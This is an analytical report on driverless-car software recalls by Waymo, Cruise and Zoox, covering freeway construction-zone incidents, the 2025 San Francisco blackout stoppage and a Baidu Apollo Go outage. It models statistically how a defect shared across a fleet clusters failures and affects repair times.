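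Waymo and the press give different dates for its return to freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, four days before the last car had the update. The press reported the return on 29 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*), and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives that as the date when service restarted in Phoenix. Both dates could be right if Waymo drove on freeways without public passengers for the first month. It would have had good reason to do so after changing how its cars balance one danger against another.

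### Eleven more entries in the autumn

The June remedy did not keep the cars out of closed lanes. Waymo's second freeway recall, 26E086, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, the company changed its operations to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but on 9 November three more cars entered lanes marked closed by cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

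In the autumn incidents, police patrol cars and construction vehicles, not only cones, marked some of the closures, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Wilkins quotes the defect description as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which is broad enough to include both of the causes that Waymo gave in June.

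Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The raw rates are similar, but the update may still have helped, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving during part of the spring, expanded its California service in August and had more cars by the autumn. Waymo hasn't published how many closures its cars encountered.

Waymo lists no incidents between 29 July and 30 September, although its cars were back on freeways. At the autumn rate, there would have been about 18 in those nine weeks. Waymo may have run few freeway trips at first, or it may have left earlier incidents off the list. A September release may also have weakened something that the June update had corrected, as the August 2025 release had done with school buses. The software versions in the October incidents would help to settle this.

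Koopman had doubted Waymo's fixes before the autumn entries. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, about the June recall, he questioned whether the company's process for validating quick fixes was credible. He also asked why Waymo hadn't treated the fixes as recalls from the start, since it later accepted that the problems were safety defects.

A planned ramp closure and a coned-off freeway lane are both ordinary roadworks, and a driver who had just been reprimanded for entering one would be careful around the other. Waymo could reply that its April measures were aimed at closed ramps and may have worked there, but in May the cars still drove between cones on the freeway itself.

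Koopman's criticism applies even more strongly to the 6 November change. Like the flood restrictions, it relied on Waymo knowing where the hazard would be, and it failed within three days. Road crews can close a lane at short notice, and police can close one without any. Keeping every car off every freeway is much more expensive, but it doesn't depend on a list of closures.

The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gives 3,871, but that was the June total. The June recall included only cars with the fifth-generation ADS, because Waymo's other cars could not drive on freeways without a human. The November recall includes both the fifth and sixth generations, so some sixth-generation cars had presumably gained that ability by then.

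### A traffic break and California's freeway ban

According to the California DMV, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. If both the DMV and Waymo have their dates right, these cars would be among the eight in Waymo's list, and the three cars on 9 November would be a separate group. The DMV's description suggests one closure, while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the cars entered on separate occasions. Both accounts could be right, because the cars could have entered the same closure at different times.

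The next day, the California Highway Patrol (CHP) ran a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that crews could clear debris. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, forcing everyone behind them to slow down (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). This opens a stretch of empty road ahead where crews can work.

A Waymo car drove past the slowed traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars, at one point with its turn signal on. It briefly used the shoulder, Rivers reports. According to Freedom Bunker, several officers had to block it with their cars before it stayed back, and the California Highway Patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident.

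Waymo hasn't explained the software's decision. It may have treated the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles to overtake. A traffic break has no cones or signs, and the closure moves with the police. The June remedy doesn't clearly cover traffic breaks, since its improved response to emergency vehicles applied only where the car detected a possible construction zone.

Hogan admits that his first traffic break confused him. He still slowed down, because a police car swerving in front of him with its lights on was an obvious signal to do so. A driver can follow it without knowing what the manoeuvre is called, but the software apparently needed to recognise the situation before it could respond properly.

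On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It found that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", citing their repeated entry into zones where workers and equipment were present, and mentioned the events of 18 May and November (KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). The cars could still use surface streets, so the ban was much narrower than the 2023 suspension of Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV imposed it under rules it had adopted in April 2026.

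The order has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The traffic break therefore affects what Waymo must prove, even though the DMV based its finding of an imminent hazard on the construction zones.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

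The date of this national pause is uncertain. The public learned of it on 17 November, along with the DMV's order. But Tiền Phong reports that all 4,488 cars had received an interim remedy by 11 November, and Rivers describes that remedy as keeping them off freeways. If both are right, Waymo had stopped freeway trips nationwide by the day of the California order and announced the pause six days later. The pause was apparently still in force at the start of December, with no final remedy for the recall.

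### Recurring incursions or unusual circumstances

Waymo and the DMV describe the cars' entries into closed freeway lanes differently. Waymo's account of the recall says that a car may enter a closed lane in "unusual circumstances" and that none of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, The Straits Times reported. The company also called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). The DMV stresses that they happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (WOKV, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

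Waymo is right that the entries are rare compared with the amount of driving. The company provides more than half a million trips a week, or roughly three million in the 40 days that produced the 11 autumn entries. Probably only a minority of those trips used a freeway, and fewer still passed roadworks, but 11 entries would be a small fraction of even a much smaller number of freeway trips.

Waymo lists no collisions among the 13 spring entries either, which makes 24 entries without a crash, but this record can't rule out a risk that would be unacceptable near a road crew. If one entry in ten led to a collision and the entries were independent, there would still be an 8% chance of seeing none in 24. The entries probably weren't independent, since several cars may have driven through the same zone on the same night, and that makes the evidence weaker.

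Unlike other road users, the crew stand in a closed lane because they have been told that traffic will stay out of it, and they may have their backs to the traffic. A low rate of closed-lane entries per trip doesn't help them much if, one night, their cones confuse the software as Waymo cars keep arriving.

The DMV's reading is the better basis for deciding whether the cars should be on freeways. Waymo tried restrictions in April, new software in June and narrower operation in November, but its cars entered closed lanes again after each attempt. The incidents also involved groups of five, seven and three cars, each on a single day, so "isolated" is not a fair description.

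### An officer hidden by passing traffic

Waymo's other November recall, 26E087, also covers 4,488 vehicles. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car approached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped at the stop line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Vehicles crossing the intersection then blocked its view of the officer. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction (AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*).

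The car had understood the officer's signal and obeyed it, but according to Tiền Phong, the software did not keep the instruction in force while it couldn't detect the officer. Zoox's software had lost track of a person beside the vehicle a year earlier, but Waymo's also lost an order. Software has to keep revising its estimate of where a hidden pedestrian is, because they may have moved, whereas an order to stop still applies when a passing bus hides the officer who gave it.

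It's harder to say when the order does expire. A rule of "stay until the officer waves you on" would have prevented this crash, but it could leave a car blocking the road if the officer left after the traffic lights came back on. The car might look for other signs that manual control has ended, such as several vehicles from its own direction crossing safely. It might also ask remote assistance, but remote staff can give the wrong answer, as happened in the Austin school bus case.

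Waymo says this is the only collision it has linked to the defect, but its cars have probably made the same error at other times without crashing. The error requires an officer to stop the car, something to hide the officer, and the intersection to look clear. A crash also requires another vehicle in the way. Without one, the car would drive through against the officer's order, and the officer might be the only person who noticed.

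Waymo began installing updates in mid-September, about four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It had restricted its cars within a day of the San Antonio flood, but a similar restriction would have been difficult for hand signals because officers may direct traffic at any intersection without warning. Waymo could have taken the narrower measure of making cars wait for a human's approval whenever they lost sight of an officer who had signaled them to stop.

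Waymo filed the recall after discussing with NHTSA how robotaxis should respond to people directing traffic. By then, the whole fleet had been using the new software for less than two weeks, which is too short a time to tell whether it had fixed a flaw with one known collision.

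## The San Francisco blackout in which many Waymo cars stopped at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, or about 130,000 customers according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars began stopping at intersections and in traffic lanes. At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area, which is more than a quarter of the number covered by Waymo's school bus recall.

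In most of the recalls, a defect caused trouble in one car or a handful at a time. During the blackout, hundreds of identical cars faced the same problem in one afternoon, and many of them stopped at once, even though each was doing more or less what Waymo had designed it to do.

### Asking for confirmation at a dark signal

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first asks remote assistance to confirm that it can cross safely, and waits for an answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its blog post about the blackout, that it had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. They had worked well enough in smaller outages.

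Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's robotaxi services, that at about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to staff rose well above normal and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections until they got an answer.

Some traffic signals had been dark since noon, and Waymo doesn't say why the surge came five hours later. Night was falling by then and the streets were congested, either of which could have lowered the software's confidence in what it detected. The outage may also have spread.

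A made-up example shows why the number of cars matters. Suppose each car sends the staff a request once every ten minutes of driving, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. With 100 cars, the staff get about ten requests a minute and can answer each one quickly. With 400 cars, they get about 40 a minute, twice what they can handle, so a queue forms.

The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If *N* cars share staff who can answer *C* requests a minute, and each car drives for *T* minutes between requests, the average wait in an overloaded system settles at about *N*/*C* − *T*. With 400 cars, 20 answers a minute and 10 minutes of driving between requests, the wait is 400/20 − 10, or ten minutes. Each car then spends half its time waiting, so about 200 cars are stopped at any moment. In the fleet of 100, which runs the same software, each request delayed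 a car by only a few seconds.

The real situation was worse than this example because stopped cars can block others. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in images of the blackout were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, staff may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car as a separate case. Helping the car at the back first does no good because the cars ahead still block it.

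The backlog may not explain every stop. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, and a car with no connection would wait at an intersection just like a car in the backlog. Waymo's accounts don't mention this. Its connection records would show how many cars had lost contact.

### Blocked streets and a hotline on hold

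The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, which runs the city's Muni buses and trams, described the effects on the city in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Its account and Waymo's filing give this sequence for 20 December:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
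| About 3:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation surge |
| 5:14 | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 | The city sends firefighters to another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of the units |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives the most reports of stopped cars |

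The car at the substation probably stopped for a reason other than the backlog, since it was there more than two hours before the surge. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in those early hours. That may be true, but firefighters still had to leave their normal duties to move that car.

The reports peaked after Waymo had suspended service, possibly because the suspension didn't move cars that were already waiting for a response. Cars returning to their depots also still had to cross dark signals and may have sent new requests about them. Waymo had cars pull over and park, and brought them back in waves, which should have reduced the number of new requests.

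City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day, most of which were unrelated to robotaxis.

Waymo later acknowledged that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. So the requests tied up people the fire service needed to reach to get the cars moved. The long hold times also suggest that Waymo was short of staff, regardless of any problems with the cellular network.

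SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked Muni vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency thinks its records miss many cases because its staff were busy keeping the buses running. It also says it can't easily separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the blackout itself.

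### How many cars stopped

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area, where it had 829 cars. That is an average of nearly two long stops per car, though some cars may have had none and others several. SFCTA confused stops with cars when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

The CPUC's definition covers stops where a car "cannot proceed" without outside help. Waymo says it can't always tell afterwards whether a car needed the help, and that the total of 1,593 stops includes waits in ordinary traffic jams. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, the cars would have made about three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings without such a stop.

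After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. This leaves at most 63 stops in which somebody had to retrieve the car, which agrees with the count of "at least 63" from a city hearing in March. Some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city recorded at least four such incidents.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo representative Jack Stoddard, speaking at a CPUC conference on 9 January, said only that a "small number" of the company's cars had obstructed first responders. He declined to say how many cars had stalled because the number might be a trade secret. Waymo did not publish the count of stops until three weeks later.

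At the March hearing, Waymo still declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had for each car, or when it would be able to respond faster. Without the staffing ratio, the city can't estimate how large an emergency the system could handle, or whether a fleet twice the size would need twice the staff.

### Fewer questions and earlier warnings

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there evidence that a dark signal has lost power. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, as saying that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. In the example above, this lengthens *T*, which shortens the queue without adding staff.

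The company also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so it can act sooner. On the day of the blackout, Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after the surge in requests. Waymo told the hearing that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and set up a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks to keep cars from crossing when they shouldn't, and cars in a marked region lose that protection. If the software sometimes mistakes a working signal for a dark one, the mistake matters more where nobody is checking. Accepting that risk seems reasonable during a blackout, when most signals are dark and every car moves cautiously, if Waymo marks the right area.

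The new measures are also specific to power cuts. After an earthquake, cars might send requests for help with rubble, closed streets and people directing traffic. A blackout marker and an alert based on the number of requests about dead signals would do little for those problems. More staff would help with any of them, as would cars that could get out of the way without waiting for a reply.

San Francisco asked the CPUC to address this wider problem. It wants robotaxi companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult the city on them, test them in joint exercises and revise them as the fleets grow. It also wants data on the number, length and location of stops. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued for regulating remote assistance itself, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*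 (2025).

Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the agency's new rules needed to address. It called the blackout "a novel challenge", and the outage was much larger than any its cars had met before, but the hotline had already failed in a earlier incident. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after Mayor Daniel Lurie sent a text. In December, Lurie had to contact the company again, this time calling its chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the road, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*.

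### No recall for the blackout

Waymo doesn't appear to have filed a recall over the blackout, and it hasn't said why. Koopman told Fortune that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the software in the cars. That is one possible reason not to file a recall, because recalls cover vehicles and their equipment, not a shortage of people to answer questions.

That argument has limits, because the cars' software controlled when they requested help and where they waited, and Waymo's remedy included an update to the whole fleet. Cruise filed a recall after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, even though that car, like Waymo's, had worked as designed. Standing in front of an ambulance for 40 minutes also seems at least as important to safety as Zoox's lane-line crossings.

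### Apollo Go in Wuhan

A second fleet stopped three months later, though there was no blackout. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. In a video cited by The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Police said nobody was hurt.

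One passenger, Mr Lu, spent nearly two hours in a car that had stopped on an elevated road with trucks passing on both sides, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓*. He couldn't get through on the emergency button. The car eventually drove itself to the edge of the road, but he was still afraid to get out and waited until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived.

The police's preliminary explanation, "system failure", could refer to the cars or to a central service. Baidu had not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Customer service told passengers there was a network problem. According to an unsourced account in 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped because their software treated stopping as the safest response.

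A central failure seems more likely than a separate fault in each car. The cars stopped on different roads on the same evening, with no reported event on the streets that would explain it. Mr Lu's car also moved again before anyone reached it, which is consistent with a restored connection. A bad software update could also have stopped many cars together, and Baidu might then have repaired it remotely. The update's installation times and the cars' connection records would distinguish a bad update from a lost connection.

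If the cloud account is right, Apollo Go's cars depended more on their central service than Waymo's did. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark signals while the staff were overloaded, but the cars in Wuhan stopped even on open road, where they had no difficult decision to make.

The Chinese authorities reacted much more strongly than California's. They stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles (The Straits Times, *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*) and ordered a safety review of the whole industry. Permits resumed gradually after the review ended in late June (The Straits Times, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze*, 2026). Waymo reopened most of its San Francisco service the day after the blackout, but Apollo Go took about four months to resume service in Wuhan, and then only in some outer districts.

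A draft national standard completed in June would require a driverless car to respond safely by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, 凤凰网 reported. Such a rule would have applied to both fleets. A car could comply by pulling over to the edge of the road or by stopping in its lane, but only pulling over would leave room for an ambulance.

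## What the cases have in common and how a shared defect changes risk

Cruise, Waymo and Zoox filed 17 recalls of their driving software between August 2022 and November 2026. The "days to full fix" below run from the first known event until every affected car had the final correction.

| Recall | Trigger | What failed | Vehicles | Known events before the fix | Days to full fix | Happened again |
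|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise 22E-072 | Oncoming car speeding in a turn lane | Prediction | 80 | 1 | 33 | None reported |
| Cruise 23E-029 | Bus whose rear section hid its front | Prediction | 300 | 1 | 2 | None reported |
| Cruise 23E-086 | Pedestrian on the ground in front of the car | Collision detection | 950 | 1 | Never on driverless cars | Unknown: driverless service never reopened |
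| Cruise 24E-067 | Road user coming up fast from behind | Perception, prediction and planning | 1,194 | Up to 8 | About 1,060 | Unknown: driverless service never reopened |
| Waymo 24E-013 | Pickup towed at an angle | Prediction | 444 | 2 | 32 | Possibly, with a towed tree |
| Waymo 24E-049 | Pole in an alley | Perception and map | 672 | 1 | 16 | None reported |
| Waymo 25E-034 | Chain or gate | Perception or planning | 1,212 | 16 | 753 | Yes |
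| Waymo 25E084 | Stopped school bus | Prediction and planning | 3,067 | At least 13 | 56 | Yes, perhaps from other causes |
| Waymo 26E026 | Flooded fast road | Planning | 3,791 | 1 | No final fix published | Yes, on flooded streets in May |
| Waymo 26E035 | Freeway construction zone | Perception or planning | 3,871 | 13 | 79 | Yes |
| Waymo 26E086 | Closed freeway lane | Perception and planning | 4,488 | 11 | No final fix yet | Freeway trips suspended |
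| Waymo 26E087 | Police officer hidden by traffic | Keeping an order in force | 4,488 | 1 | 182 | Too early to tell |
| Zoox 25E-019 | Cyclist near a crosswalk, or fast motorcycle behind | Prediction | 258 | 4 | 197 | No |
| Zoox 25E-029 | Car stopping halfway out of a driveway | Prediction | 270 | 1 | 9 | None reported |
| Zoox 25E037 | Person lying beside the vehicle | Perception | 270 | 1 | 13 | None reported |
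| Zoox 25E090 | Queues and route changes near intersections | Several functions | 332 | 62 | 115 | Unknown |
| Zoox 26E044 | Heavy smoke at a fire | Perception and planning | 105 | 1 | 25 | None reported |

The event counts are minimums. In its report on the spring freeway entries, Waymo lists 13 but says it restricted freeway driving after "these and other events". NHTSA counted four collisions in the Zoox hard-braking case, while Zoox described only two.

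The companies finished a final fix on their driverless cars in 14 of the 17 cases. Seven of those fixes took 33 days or less, and each dealt with a narrow situation after one or two known events. The other seven took at least 56 days, and most involved several causes or a common trigger, such as a gate. Cases with slow repairs also tended to have more events, partly because the defect had more time to cause them. The hand-signal recall is the exception, with one known crash and a six-month wait.

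In 14 of the cases, every affected car had the fix by the date of the company's latest recall report. The three exceptions are Cruise's pull-over recall and Waymo's recalls over flooded roads and closed freeway lanes.

### Whether the fixes held

Only Waymo has clear cases of repeated mistakes, and they all involve ordinary things such as gates, school buses, floodwater and closed lanes. But Waymo's fleet in November 2026 was more than 40 times the size of Zoox's robotaxi fleet in July, so its cars had far more chances to repeat a mistake. The lack of repeats at Zoox doesn't show that its fixes are better.

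A period without collisions after a fix can also be misleading. Cruise's bus defect took ten weeks to cause its first collision, and the corrected software then ran for about 31 weeks without another. If the update had changed nothing and collisions happened at random at a constant rate, the chance that the second wait would be at least *c* times as long as the first would be 1/(1 + *c*). Here *c* is about three, so even a useless update would be followed by a wait this much longer than the first about one time in four.

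Cruise's fleet was growing during those months, which makes the lack of repeat collisions somewhat more convincing. Cruise also had a specific explanation for the error and said it had determined that the collision would not happen again, but nobody could have established that from the collision record alone.

The evidence is better for Zoox's hard braking. NHTSA examined data on hard-braking events, most of which did not lead to a collision, so it had far more than four crashes to count. The same approach might work for other defects if regulators could see how often cars nearly made the mistake.

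### Single failures and clusters

Nine of the 17 recalls list a single event, and most of the others list events spread over weeks or years. But several cars failed close together in the cases of the towed truck, the freeway entries and the San Francisco blackout (which led to no recall).

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May 2026, once on one day, five times on another and seven times on a third. If entries happened independently and at a constant rate, the variance of the daily count would be about equal to its mean. The mean is 0.34 a day and the variance is 1.86, more than five times as large. Freeway restrictions explain some of the days without entries, but the ratio stays at about five even if half of the 38 days are excluded as days without freeway driving.

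A shared defect alone doesn't explain this pattern, because every car had the defect on all 38 days, yet Waymo lists no entry for 35 of those days.

### A probability model

Suppose a fleet has *N* vehicles. Let *q* be the chance that a particular defect exists and *p* the chance that a defective car encounters the defect's trigger on a given day. Assume each encounter causes one failure.

In one version of the fleet, each car has the defect with probability *q*, independently of the rest, as if a different team had programmed each one. In the other, all the cars run the same software, so either every car has the defect (with probability *q*) or none does.

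The expected number of failures in a day is *Nqp* in both versions. The variances differ:

- Separate defects: *Nqp*(1 − *qp*)
- One shared defect: *qNp*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)(*Np*)²

In the formula for the shared defect, the first term comes from chance variation in which cars meet the trigger. The second comes from uncertainty about whether the defect exists. The expected number of failures is *Np* if it does and zero if it doesn't, and the variance between those two outcomes is *q*(1 − *q*)(*Np*)², which grows with the square of the fleet's size.

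In a hypothetical example with 4,000 cars, there is a 1% chance that the defect exists and a 0.1% chance that a defective car meets the trigger in a day.

| Failures in one day | Separate defects | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Chance of none | 96.1% | 99.0% |
| Chance of two or more | 0.08% | 0.9% |
| Chance of four or more | 0.00001% | 0.6% |

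Two or more failures are about 12 times as likely with a shared defect, and four or more are tens of thousands of times as likely. But the fleet with identical cars has more days without any failure, so its safety record will usually look better until several cars fail on the same day.

When *q* and *p* are small, the variance with a shared defect is about 1 + *Np* times the variance with separate defects. In this example *Np* is 4, so the ratio is about 5. With 40,000 cars it would be about 41.

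Most of the recalled defects surfaced much less often than this. Waymo's school bus defect caused at least 13 known events in 56 days, which makes *Np* about 0.23 and the ratio about 1.2. In daily counts, such a defect is hard to distinguish from separate flaws in separate cars, which helps explain why so many of the recalls began with one car. The same defects would cause clusters of events more often in a much bigger fleet.

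The 1% in the example applies to one particular defect, and the chance that a release has at least one defect must be far higher. Five of Waymo's recall reports date the affected systems from 17 March 2022. If the flaws themselves also date from then, Waymo's cars had all five from that day until December 2023.

If a defect certainly exists, *q* is 1 and the second term of the variance disappears. The model then predicts independent failures with no unusual clustering. It can produce days like 18 May only if *p* changes from day to day for many cars at once.

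### A trigger that reaches every car

Suppose that on one day in 1,000, a storm or a power cut raises *p* from 0.001 to 0.2 for every car in the fleet. The average value of *p* rises only to about 0.0012.

On that day, the expected number of failures in a fleet of 4,000 cars with a shared defect would be 800 instead of four. A fleet with separate defects would have about 40 defective cars and an average of eight failures. The storm causes a cluster of failures in both fleets, but the cluster is a hundred times bigger if every car has the defect. Across all days, the variance with a shared defect rises from 0.20 to about 6.6.

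The blackout was close to the extreme case. Waymo's confirmation checks were built into its fleet, so the only uncertainty was when an outage would be large enough for the cars' requests for confirmation to overwhelm the staff. Three hours of blackout in one part of a city mattered more than months of normal driving.

Harm can grow faster than the number of failures. Two cars that hit two poles in the same hour do about twice the damage of one, but cars that stop at the same time do disproportionately more harm because they block each other and compete for the same remote assistance staff. If harm grows with the square of the number of cars that fail together, the expected harm in the 4,000-car example is nearly five times higher with a shared defect, even though *p* is still 0.001 and the average number of failures is the same.

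A shared defect may also leave much of the driving system intact. In its school bus report, Waymo argues that the sensors and software for avoiding people "remained fully functional" while a car drove past a bus. A car that wrongly passes a bus may therefore still brake for a child. This protection would be weaker in Zoox's smoke recall because the defective software may fail to detect the hazard itself.

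### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simpler way to account for failures that copies share. In the beta-factor model, developed in the 1970s for nuclear plants, a fraction β (beta) of a component's failures have a common cause that disables all the copies at once, and the rest are independent.

Suppose a cooling pump and its spare each have a 1% chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If β, the share of failures that come from a common cause, is 10%, the chance of a common failure is 0.1%, and the chance of two independent failures is 0.9% of 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.108%, almost 11 times the chance if all failures were independent. Nearly all of this risk comes from the common cause, so adding a third identical pump would hardly help.

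The model does not distinguish between cars having the same flaw and cars meeting its trigger at the same time, which are separate things in a robotaxi fleet. For errors in the code of identical cars, the fact that two copies of a program normally give the same answer to the same input could justify setting β at 1. The model would then predict that the entire fleet fails whenever one car does, and none of the 17 recalls describes anything like that.

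A more useful measure is the share of failures that come from a trigger reaching several cars together. Twelve of the 13 spring freeway entries fell on days with other entries, which would suggest a β of about 0.9 if same-day entries had the same cause. β would be much lower for the 16 collisions with chains and gates, because they were spread over two years. The company therefore needs a separate β for each kind of trigger, and it has few observations of the triggers that matter most.

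The basic model is also too crude for a fleet because it assumes that a common cause disables every unit. Engineers have extended it with separate probabilities for two, three or more units failing together. The extended model fits the freeway cases better because a lane closure affects only the cars that drive past it.

### How a fleet pools its experience

Identical software also has a large advantage. When the company finds a flaw in one car, it can correct the flaw in every car.

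In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. The number of cars in its recalls has since grown from 3,067 to 4,488, so if each still drives as much, the fleet now covers about 2.9 million miles a week. Cruise estimated that the flaw behind its pull-over crash could cause a dangerous collision every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have one such collision about every 3.5 to 34 weeks on average, while a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would have one about every 800 to 8,000 years.

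A fleet must drive about three times the average interval between occurrences to have a 95% chance of encountering the flaw at least once. For a flaw at the rare end of Cruise's range, that would take Waymo nearly two years, and its software would have changed many times by then.

The number of further failures depends on how far the fleet drives before the company finishes the fix. If the flaw causes a failure once every 10 million miles and the fix takes 25 days, Waymo's fleet would drive about 10 million miles and have one more failure on average. If the fix took 182 days, as in the hand-signal recall, the fleet would drive about 75 million miles and have seven or eight more.

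In a larger fleet, a flaw appears sooner, but after about the same total number of miles. The fleet then drives more miles during the repair, so a company that doubles its fleet must halve its repair time to keep the number of further failures from growing. Repair times in these recalls did not fall as fleets grew. Cruise fixed 300 cars in two days in 2023, while Waymo needed 56 days for 3,067 cars in 2025 and 79 days for 3,871 in 2026. The defects were different, and harder ones may take longer, but repair time clearly depends on more than how fast a company can send an update to its cars.

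Even so, pooling can outweigh the disadvantages of a shared defect, at least on average. In the earlier example with separate defects, about 40 of the 4,000 cars have the flaw. If each is repaired only after it fails, much as people mostly learn from their own mistakes, about 12 would fail in the first year.

With a shared defect, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of four a day until the company fixes the software. If the fix takes 25 days, the second outcome produces about 100 failures, but the average over both outcomes is only about one. Shared software has fewer failures on average in the first year unless the fix takes longer than about ten months, but it carries a small chance of about 100 failures in less than a month.

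All this assumes that somebody notices the first failure. Zoox and Waymo have both used their own monitoring to find failures that hurt nobody, but Waymo once took more than two months to learn of a damaged chain. A company can run a fleet for millions of miles without discovering a flaw if its monitoring doesn't flag the result as a mistake.

### Whether a better average is enough

Waymo's supporters can reply that all this matters little if its cars crash much less often than people do. Axios reported that when Waymo announced the school bus recall, it said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That is a reduction of about 92%.

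Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, reported a similar result in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, published in the peer-reviewed journal Traffic Injury Prevention. Compared with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 85% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

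These differences are large, and individual crashes don't refute them, because one more crash has little effect on a comparison over tens of millions of miles. The Straits Times mentions one such crash, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a Santa Monica elementary school in January 2026. Both NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating it.

The argument works for harms that simply add up. If each failure does the same damage, the expected total depends only on the expected number of failures, not on whether ten collisions happen in one afternoon or over ten months.

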